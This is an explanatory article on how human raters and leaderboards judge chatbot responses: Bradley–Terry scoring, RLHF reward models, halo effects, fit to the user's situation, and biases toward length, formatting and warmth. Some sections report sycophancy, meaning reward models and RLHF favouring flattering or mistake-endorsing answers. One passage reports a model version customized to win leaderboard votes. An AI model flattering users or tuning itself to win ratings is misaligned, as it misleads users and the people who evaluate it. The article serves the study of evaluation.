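# How human raters judge AI responses: fluency and warmth versus fit to the user's situation

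## What human raters do and where their ratings go

A human rater reads an AI chatbot's responses and scores them, or picks the better of two. Chatbot developers depend on raters because most of what users ask for, such as advice, an explanation or a difficult letter, has no standard answer to check a response against. Companies and researchers use the ratings to compare models. Companies also use them to train models, so preferences that many raters share influence responses the raters never see.

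It is harder to tell what the ratings measure, because raters may reward several qualities that often occur together. One is fit, meaning how well a response serves the circumstances, needs and aims of the person who asked. Raters may also reward polish (fluent wording, length, tidy layout), assertiveness (how confidently the response states its claims) or warmth (a friendly, caring or validating tone). When a response gains points for its polish, assertiveness or warmth without serving the user any better, the gain is a style bias.

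### Who rates, and how

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate responses for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It found them through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. Academic researchers more often use crowdworkers, who take on short paid tasks through an online marketplace. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers through the marketplace Prolific and accepted only native English speakers with a perfect approval record.

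Much of the money now goes to domain experts. Start-ups such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Mercor's contractors grade a model's financial memo or legal brief against a rubric, a written list of specific criteria (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). According to the company's website at the time, Mercor paid its contractors about 2 million dollars a day. By August it was paying more than 4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI has its own AI trainers, whom Schwartz likened to the thousands of people who check Google's search results in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026).

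Ordinary users also rate responses whenever they press a thumbs-up button. The best-known public collection of their judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors type any question, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes in the site's first nine months.

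These visitors are first-party raters, who asked the question themselves and know why. Contractors are usually third-party raters, who judge on behalf of a stranger. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to infer as best they could what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who saw only the prompt might infer something other than what the user intended.

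Raters judge responses in a few standard ways. In absolute scoring, the rater places one response on a scale. The InstructGPT contractors rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up or ignored a constraint in the instruction. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses. In a written critique, the rater gives reasons in their own words. Critiques are slow to write and hard to turn into numbers, but they are the only one of the three forms that records why the rater judged a response good or bad.

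Pairwise comparison is popular because thousands of strangers will never agree on what a 5 means. Chiang and colleagues gave this as their reason for asking visitors only which answer was better. Individual raters are also inconsistent. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of the same item within a short time, with most of the changes in the middle of the scale. But comparison is not clearly better. Hosking and colleagues collected absolute scores while showing two responses at a time, because earlier work had found that raters agree best that way. A simple choice between two responses also produces a winner even when both are useless, unless the rater has a button for saying so.

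### From choices to scores

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking, since most voters see only a few of the possible pairings. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, which chess and Go federations also use to rank players, as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes. Each competitor *i* has a score *s*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

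$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give even chances. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the votes that people actually cast are most probable.

Suppose chatbot X wins 60 of 100 votes against chatbot Y. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so X's score is about 0.41 higher than Y's. If Y also wins 60 of 100 votes against Z, X's score is about 0.81 higher than Z's, and the formula gives X a 69% chance of beating Z, even though nobody has compared the two yet.

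Chatbot Arena publishes a rescaled version of these scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the assumptions behind them, including an unbiased sample of match-ups and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They suggest this is because people judge near-copies on the few details where they differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. A more basic limit is that a win on substance and a win on looks raise a score by the same amount.

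### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that human raters are predicted to prefer. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to single responses instead of whole models. The InstructGPT procedure is a convenient example for tracing a single judgement.

A contractor reads a prompt with between four and nine responses and ranks them. A ranking of four contains six pairwise choices, a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Take just one of them: response A above response B. Together with the choices on some 33,000 prompts, it becomes training data for a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward *r*. For each recorded choice, training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

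$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

which shrinks as the reward for the preferred response climbs above the reward for the other. This is the formula from the leaderboard, with rewards in place of scores. One choice hardly moves the network. What moves it is whatever the winners have in common across thousands of prompts, and if winners tend to be friendlier than losers, friendliness will serve as a predictor.

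The chatbot itself is trained next. It writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) that come with no human ratings. The reward model scores each response by predicting how much the contractors would like it. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to write more like the responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard result: in the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e* raised to the power β*r*, where *r* is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally useful kinds of response, one friendlier than the other, and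 the starting model writes each kind half the time. If raters choose the friendlier one in 60 comparisons out of 100, the reward gap is 0.41. The trained model then writes the friendlier kind 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5, and 98% with β at 10. At 98%, nearly every user gets the friendlier kind, including those who would have chosen the other.

Shapira and colleagues proved the general point for an idealized form of training. In that case, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward among the responses the starting model would write. They then tested for this pattern in sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. For each of many prompts in which a user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and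 scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses earned the higher average reward. Choosing the top-scoring response from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which were the majority. The experiment measured reward models, not the people whose ratings train them, so the step from a rater's bias to a biased reward rests here on the mathematics. That step is broadly consistent with events in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

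Individual quirks matter much less than shared ones because they largely cancel out, as when one rater loves bullet points and another cannot stand them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) attributes the danger to influences that act on many raters at once, such as shared working conditions, though it presents this as a plausible path, not a measured effect. The problem remains even without a reward model. Some newer methods, which Lambert (2025) groups with RLHF as preference fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the chatbot directly on the recorded choices, which still come from the same people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, lists wordiness, sycophancy and labellers' biases among the things RLHF can amplify.

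Ratings are harder to interpret when similar raters supply the training data and then judge the resulting model. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was based on, 85% of the time. To check whether the model had simply learned this group's peculiarities, OpenAI hired a second group that had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the preference wasn't peculiar to the first group, but the comparison can't detect a bias that both groups shared.

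### Halo effects and the limits of agreement

One reason to expect shared biases is the halo effect, the tendency of one good or bad impression to influence judgements of unrelated qualities. Elangovan and colleagues blame this effect when people assume a text is true because it is easy to read.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect in an attention check. Among the ordinary responses, they planted some that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to contain false statements or contradict themselves. The crowdworkers gave the misplaced response the lower rating over 97% of the time, which showed they were paying attention. Yet they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although their instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people form an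 early opinion of a response and then find faults that fit it.

People's early opinion of a product can also differ from how well it works in use. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Most rating is a one-off test, and the researchers add that looks matter most in such tests and less as people keep using a product.

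Raters are usually checked by measuring how often they agree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues thought quite high for such a complex task. Two people choosing at random between pairs of responses would agree half the time. But agreement measures reliability, and people who use ratings want validity, which means that the ratings capture what they are supposed to capture. Raters can agree and still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can be consistently three kilos off.

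*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) showed that raters can agree closely with their own partners and still disagree with other raters. Six pairs of researchers received the same chatbot dialogues and the same one-line definitions of the qualities to score, and each pair wrote its own detailed guidelines. Two of the pairs rescored and discussed the same items until the partners in each pair reached a high level of agreement. Agreement between these two pairs on "information content" was low, because one pair scored how specific a response was, while the other scored its length in sentences and whether it was correct. They agreed much more closely on "appropriateness", without having spoken to each other, so people evidently understand some qualities in much the same way. The pairs were the paper's own authors acting as separate laboratories, so the study is more a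 demonstration than a survey. But the paper also cites a larger study of summaries in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well among themselves, and experts agreed among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

Given the halo effect, agreement among raters seems less reassuring, because raters who are all swayed by the same attractive surface qualities will agree more.

### The tenant's question

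In a hypothetical case, a tenant writes to a chatbot, "My landlord says I have to be out by Friday. What do I do?"

Response A is long, fluent and comforting. It opens with sympathy for a stressful week, then explains what to pack first, how to find a van at short notice and whom to tell about the new address. Response B is short and plain. It asks where the tenant lives and whether the landlord gave written notice, and warns the tenant not to leave before checking whether the landlord can require it.

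Response A assumes that the tenant has to leave, which may be true. Whether they do depends on the tenancy, the notice and the local law, and the tenant has mentioned none of these. If the landlord has no right to insist on Friday, good packing advice helps the tenant leave a home they didn't have to leave by then. Response B offers no comfort and doesn't resolve anything, and a reader has to think briefly about evictions to see why it asks its two questions.

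A contractor asked to compare the two responses has never met the tenant, may live under different housing law, won't learn what happened on Friday, and has a queue of other comparisons waiting. Hosking and colleagues expect people in that position to look for shortcuts and to rely more on surface qualities than on anything that takes effort to check. The contractor may therefore pick a response for how it reads rather than for what it does for the tenant.

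## What it means for a response to fit the user's situation

Whether a response fits depends on the person receiving it as well as on the text. Response A would suit a tenant who has already agreed to leave by Friday, but the same response could lead another tenant to lose their home.

A response fits the user's situation to the degree that it helps them pursue their aims in their actual circumstances. Those circumstances include facts the user never mentioned, such as the housing law where they live. Aims include getting comfort, as well as things too obvious to state, such as not losing one's home or files. A need is whatever the user requires to achieve those aims, whether or not they ask for it. Fit depends on the situation when the response arrives, so good advice still fits even if it turns out badly through bad luck. Poor fit does not imply blame, since the chatbot may have had no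 way of obtaining the fact that mattered.

People easily confuse fit with other qualities, such as factual correctness. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" A chatbot can truthfully list antioxidants and alertness, but the answer will be unsuitable for someone with certain health conditions. A less accurate answer can also fit the user's situation. A US cup holds about 237 millilitres, but "about 250" is close enough for a cook making soup.

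A response can follow an instruction to the letter and still not fit the user's situation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant arguably followed the instruction, but the user lost their work.

Satisfaction is how the user feels about a response, usually just after reading it, and it can differ from whether the response fits. A tenant with every right to stay might thank the chatbot for response A and prepare to move out. A student may be furious with a response that fits if it tells them, the night before a deadline, that their essay misreads the question.

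A response can fit a person's situation without improving their long-run welfare, meaning how well their life goes. If a smoker asks which shop near the station sells cigarettes after ten, naming the shop fits but doesn't improve the smoker's health. An unrequested lecture might, with luck, lead the smoker to quit, but it would be a poor answer to someone who knows the risks and is looking for a shop.

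### When style counts as bias

The claim that style biases ratings rests on a short argument:

1. Ratings rise when a response gains polish, assertiveness or warmth.
2. The added style does not serve the user any better.
3. So the rise in ratings is an error.

Experimenters can test the first premise by changing a response's style, leaving its content alone and comparing the ratings. The argument also has an unstated premise, that the rating is meant to measure how well the response serves the user. A company that only wanted to know which chatbot people enjoy would have no reason to call a rise due to charm an error. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) explains that researchers ideally need data on the underlying truth, known as a gold standard, to check whether ratings are valid. Researchers likewise need some standard of benefit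 to the user to show that a rating is too high.

The second premise is often false. Numbered steps help someone with a flooding kitchen find the right valve. A person asking how to register a parent's death may need a gentle answer as much as a complete one, though it would take experiments to find out how often warmth helps. Even confidence can be useful. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for people who rate its search results, gives the example of a search for the length of the film *Oppenheimer*. It tells raters to fail a result quoting an actor who thinks the film is "almost three hours", because such a hesitant answer doesn't give the searcher confidence that it is correct.

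A higher rating for a more stylish response is bias only if the style doesn't serve the user better. Testing this means comparing two versions of a response that differ only in style, first on their ratings and then on how well they serve the people who use them. Users of the more stylish version might understand more, work faster, decide better or receive comfort they wanted. If the ratings differ but users do equally well with both versions, the difference is bias. If the stylish version leaves users worse off, for instance by making a shaky claim sound certain, the bias is more serious. A study that records only ratings can't show whether a higher rating for style is bias.

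Whether a response fits can depend on the reader, since definitions of basic terms help a novice but slow down an expert. Raters can also be partly right to reward style. Suppose a tidier layout saves readers five seconds, and raters prefer it to the same text without that layout in 65 of 100 comparisons. Some of that margin is probably bias, but estimating how much requires deciding how many wins a five-second saving justifies.

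### The case for trusting preferences

A sceptic can object that this test lets researchers decide what is good for other people, and argue that what people prefer is the best evidence of what serves them. Users know what they have already tried, how much they can face reading tonight, and whether a brisk answer would make them give up. If they keep choosing the friendlier of two equally informative responses, the simplest explanation is that they value friendliness, and a pleasant read is itself a benefit. A researcher who calls this bias may simply have a different preference, perhaps a professional's taste for terse prose. It would then be paternalistic for a company to train its chatbot to that taste, because it would be overriding the choices of millions of people for their supposed good.

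Companies act on versions of this view. OpenAI said in its 2025 document that it wanted to maximize users' autonomy, and that it let them override as many default behaviours as possible, partly to avoid paternalism. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman and colleagues described work at Microsoft's search engine Bing that used real searchers' judgments of their own results as the gold standard and scored everyone else's judgments against them.

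Much of the objection doesn't apply to contractors' ratings, however. A contractor's preference for response A is not the tenant's, so a company can discount it without overriding anyone's choice about their own life. The objection is much stronger for first-party ratings. Even then, the value of a preference depends on what the person knew when forming it. A tenant who prefers response A probably believes that they have to leave, and would presumably change their mind on learning otherwise. People can also misjudge what works for them, as did the participants who preferred the computer menu that slowed them down. Outcome studies can check for this.

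It seems reasonable to presume that a user's own preference reflects a real benefit until someone can name a fact the user was missing or a downside the user would care about. Pointing out that users like warm responses is not enough to rebut that presumption.

### Google's two scales

Search companies had to separate fit from general quality long before chatbots. The current edition of Google's search rater guidelines, dated September 2025, is 182 pages long. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google uses about 16,000 raters, all employed by outside vendors.

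Raters give many search results two separate scores. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its own purpose, and covers its main content, its reputation and how far people can trust it. Google tells raters not to think about the query when they set this score. Needs Met measures how helpful the result is to people who typed the query:

| Needs Met rating | Meaning |
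|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific result that the searcher was clearly looking for |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for any reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for any reasonable reading of the query |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | Fails the needs of all or almost all searchers |

In one example in the *General Guidelines*, a user searches for the number of octaves on a guitar, but the result gives the number for a piano and links to a good page about pianos. Under Google's rule for such cases, "Useless is useless," the result is rated Fails to Meet even though the page gets a Page Quality score between Medium and High.

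The two scales are partly linked. An untrustworthy or outdated page can't earn Highly Meets, and a scam normally fails on both. But when someone clearly wants a particular website, Google tells raters to give that site the top Needs Met score even if its quality is very low, because people are allowed to search for any site they like.

Page Quality is broader than polish because it includes accuracy and trust. More importantly, Needs Met differs from fit because it concerns searchers in general. Raters work out what most people mean by a query and which other meanings are plausible. A page that helps most people facing eviction would score well even if it was useless to a particular tenant.

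### Who can judge fit

The person who asked knows their own aims and circumstances, which suggests that they should be the judge. In search research, *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) tested how much is lost when someone else judges. It compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had written the search topics, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written the topics, and "bronze" judges, who were neither experts nor topic authors.

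The groups often disagreed about individual documents, so the researchers checked whether this changed the ranking of search systems. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports that gold and silver rankings correlated at 0.96 on one measure of system performance and 0.94 on another, while gold and bronze rankings correlated at 0.73 and 0.66. Replacing gold judgments with silver ones therefore reversed the order of roughly 2 or 3% of the pairs of systems, and replacing them with bronze ones reversed about 14 to 17%. Expertise seems to have mattered more here than having written the topic. But the gold judges were experts too, so the comparison can't show how good the judgments would be from an ordinary user who knows their own situation but little about the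 subject.

Palotti and colleagues studied health searches, with queries such as "many red marks on legs after traveling from us". Paid medical students judged whether each page supported the correct diagnosis, in this case Rocky Mountain spotted fever. Unpaid medical students, working under time pressure in class, saw the same information but tended to judge whether the page matched the words of the query. Laypeople showed a similar tendency. Replacing the paid students with either group changed the ranking of search systems considerably, but the choice of group made no difference to the ranking when they judged how easily a patient could understand each page.

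Disagreement among judges doesn't by itself ruin a comparison of systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that when a modern search test set was judged again, the judges agreed poorly but the ranking of systems stayed stable. Shared errors are the greater danger. Thomas and colleagues give the example of judges who don't realize that a query is an attempt to reach a particular website, a mistake that more judgments from the same people can't correct. Third parties differ widely in how accurately they judge, and they can clearly improve. Measured against the searchers' own verdicts, Bing's best crowdworkers were 19% more accurate than its typical ones, its employees were 24% more accurate, and the AI model GPT-4 was 28% more accurate.

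Conversations with chatbots are hard to judge from outside. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations in which people had talked to one of four chatbots about an emotional situation and then rated the conversation. Crowdworkers then read and rated the same conversations. Their ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.32, which means they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the participants' ratings. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.58. The crowdworkers also barely agreed with one another. Averaged over many conversations, their ratings distinguished one chatbot from the rest but missed finer differences that the participants had noticed. The participants were playing assigned roles, though, and the chatbots were older than ChatGPT, so the figures may not apply to people with real troubles using current models.

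Asking raters to imagine themselves as the user doesn't solve the problem. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues gave that instruction to 124 crowdworkers in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026). The crowdworkers read conversations between two people about which film to watch. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a single rater's reliability was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. But ratings of satisfaction, trust, usefulness and many other qualities largely merged into one general impression, which is another halo effect. The study had no ratings from the film seekers themselves, so even the more reliable averages may not match what they thought.

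A small comparison in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, suggests that missing information is part of the problem. An AI model played the user and knew everything the user needed. Two human raters saw the conversation and the result but not the full need. Their ratings were closer to an outside AI judge's than to the simulated user's, although the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures.

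### Hard cases

Suppose a student tells a chatbot at nine in the evening that their scholarship application is due at midnight and only half finished, and that they feel like a failure. They ask for something kind, so a rater has good reason to reward kindness in the response. But the student also wants the scholarship and has only three hours left to apply. A response that is only kind falls short because it doesn't help with the application, though removing the kindness wouldn't improve it. The best fit is probably a few warm sentences followed by the quickest way to finish the application.

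Fit is harder to judge when the user leaves out the decisive fact. Suppose someone asks what to take for a sore back and doesn't mention that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. A response that recommends ibuprofen at the standard dose may be fine for most people but dangerous for this user, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The user may well rate it highly because they don't know that the warfarin matters. A pharmacist rating the response knows the two drugs interact, but has no way to tell that this user takes warfarin. A response that first asks about other medicines fits better, although both raters might find it less helpful at first.

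In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tested how much such facts change a judgement. They collected chatbots' answers to questions about health and money and had an AI judge score their safety from 1 to 7, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. A gap remained even when the questions included the details that users said they would disclose. The researchers didn't check the AI judge against people at scale, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

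In other cases, the user's aim threatens their own interests. Suppose someone asks for help withdrawing their pension to put all of it into one cryptocurrency. If they don't know about the tax on early withdrawal, a response that fills in the forms without mentioning it doesn't fit, because the user presumably also wants to keep their money. Praising the plan would be sycophantic. If the user knows the costs and still wants to go ahead, a response that states the main risk once and then helps fits better than one that keeps arguing. A company may still decide that its chatbot shouldn't help with some plans, and a refusal may be better for the user's long-run welfare. These are reasons to override the user's aim, and a rater who marks the helpful response down because of them is no longer judging fit.

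## Fluency, length and formatting

People tend to believe text that is easy to read, and to think better of it. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily the mind takes in information. Clear presentation and repetition both increase it. Accent can matter too. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which native speakers seemed more truthful than people with a foreign accent.

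In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read, so the effect doesn't depend on good writing. The usual explanation is that a statement that is easy to read feels familiar, and familiar statements are often true.

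Fluency is a less useful clue to accuracy when a chatbot is the writer. A person who explains eviction law clearly has probably studied it, but a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Researchers can mistake fluency for accuracy when they ask raters to score it by impression. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used impression-based rating scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

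In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) tested whether people learn more from a fluent explanation. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor explained the same scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly with notes. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. The two groups' scores on a test of what they had learned did not differ significantly.

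By this measure, the higher ratings reflected style bias. But the videos were short. Over a whole term, a fluent lecturer might keep more students coming to class, which a test after one video would not measure.

### Polished errors and plain prose

In *Style Over Substance*, first released in 2023, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and AI models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

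The result for short answers is hard to interpret, because a short answer may also leave out something useful. The result for grammar is more worrying. A tenant given the wrong notice period could lose their home, while a missing "a" or "the" seldom does any harm. Raters can see bad grammar immediately but have to look up a notice period, so many may have missed the factual errors. Others may have noticed an error and thought it minor. Wu and Aji proposed scoring accuracy and language separately. Hosking and colleagues found a related weakness when they varied how confident responses sounded.

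Current chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes in English, so raters now mostly see differences in length and layout. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested layout alone by presenting the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked the formatted version in 57% of the 60 choices.

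This study is very small. One person chose the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Soumik dropped a third volunteer's answers because that person picked "Response 1" all 30 times. The margin of error for the other two people's combined choices runs from about 44% to 70%, which is consistent with no preference or a fairly strong one. Even this range may be too narrow, because it treats the 60 choices as independent although both people judged the same pairs.

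Most of the AI judges that Soumik tested on the same pairs liked formatting far more:

| Judge | Chose the formatted version |
|---|---|
| Two people | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five AI judges were biased towards formatting rather than responding to a real gain in readability. The figures suggest that these judges predict human taste poorly, but they don't show whether formatting helps readers, because nobody measured how quickly or how well people understood the two versions. Soumik also found that the AI judges' preference for formatting was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and coding, and weakest for creative writing. He grants that formatting may make technical answers easier to read.

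GPT-4o may not be neutral about other kinds of layout. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University reported in November 2026 that GPT-4o often changed its verdict after they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. All five of Soumik's judges are models from 2024 or 2025 that their makers have since replaced, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

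### Citations as polish

AI search tools attach links to their claims. A link is evidence if the linked page supports the claim, but a reader who never opens it treats it as a sign of care, much like bold type.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four AI search tools. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. The tools whose answers seemed more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. One likely reason is that text copied closely from web pages is easy to cite accurately but less pleasant to read. Four tools are too few to establish a general rule, and all four are now out of date.

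Later work with many more raters had similar results. *Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), analyzed about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web access. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. An answer to the tenant's question about the notice period might therefore get more votes if it linked to five general housing pages than if it linked only to the right statute.

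### How far length moves votes

Scale AI also runs a chat service that occasionally shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that a response won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The remaining outcomes were losses and ties.

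*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analyzed 30,847 judgements by 227 raters. When one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Responses with Markdown beat responses without it at about the same rate.

That 73% is well above the 57% in Soumik's study, where the content was the same. Soumik's sample is too small to put much weight on the gap, but a gap is to be expected, because in ordinary comparisons the formatted response comes from a different attempt at the question. It may also be longer, better organized or more complete, and some of its wins are for those qualities.

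Raters liked length and formatting about equally, but when Ferrara and colleagues trained a small model on the raters' choices, its average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens while its use of Markdown hardly changed. So the size of a bias among raters doesn't by itself predict how far training will shift the model.

### Taking style out of the score

In 2024 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on their leaderboard and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), named after the group that started the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

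$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + g \cdot d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, *d* is the difference in style between their two responses, and *g* is how strongly voters respond to that difference. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the scores and *g* together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by their scores alone, as if every pair of responses had matched in style.

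For length, *d* starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

Suppose chatbots A and B answer many questions like the tenant's. When their answers are equally long, A wins 45 votes out of 100. When A writes 300 words and B writes 60, A wins 60 out of 100. All these numbers are invented. At equal length, *d* is 0, so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of 45/55:

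$$a - b = \ln\frac{45}{55} \approx -0.20$$

With the long answers, *d* is (300 − 60)/(300 + 60), or about 0.67, and the total has to equal the logarithm of 60/40:

$$-0.20 + 0.67g = \ln\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41$$

This gives a *g* of about 0.91. If there are 100 votes of each kind, A wins 105 of the 200 and ranks above B on the ordinary leaderboard. With style control, B ranks above A, because A is 0.20 behind after adjusting for length.

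The calculation works only because the lengths vary. If A always wrote five times as much as B and there were no other models, you couldn't tell from the votes whether people liked A or long answers. The real leaderboard avoids this by estimating a single *g* from votes on many models, which assumes that length affects voters equally whichever model wrote the answer.

LMSYS controlled for four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It rescaled the differences so that the coefficients could be compared:

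| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect on which response wins. When two models have equal scores, one extra rescaled unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it to about 51%. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

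These modest coefficients moved some models a long way:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate, and a small correction can then move a model past many others. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

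Scale AI applied a similar correction a year later, with similar effects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote long answers, dropped from first to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. Scale AI also included loading time and found that users preferred responses that took longer to arrive. It suspects that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, although slow answers may also be better in ways the formula doesn't capture.

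### What the correction misses, and what it removes

Style control removes only the effects of the features it includes. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, started with four features and later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of each response. The ranking shifted again, and Arena reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell while Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling for the original four features had therefore left some of the effect of style in the scores.

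The Llama case also shows why a fixed list is risky, since a company that trains a model to win votes can find whatever appeals to voters, including features that aren't on the list. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters.

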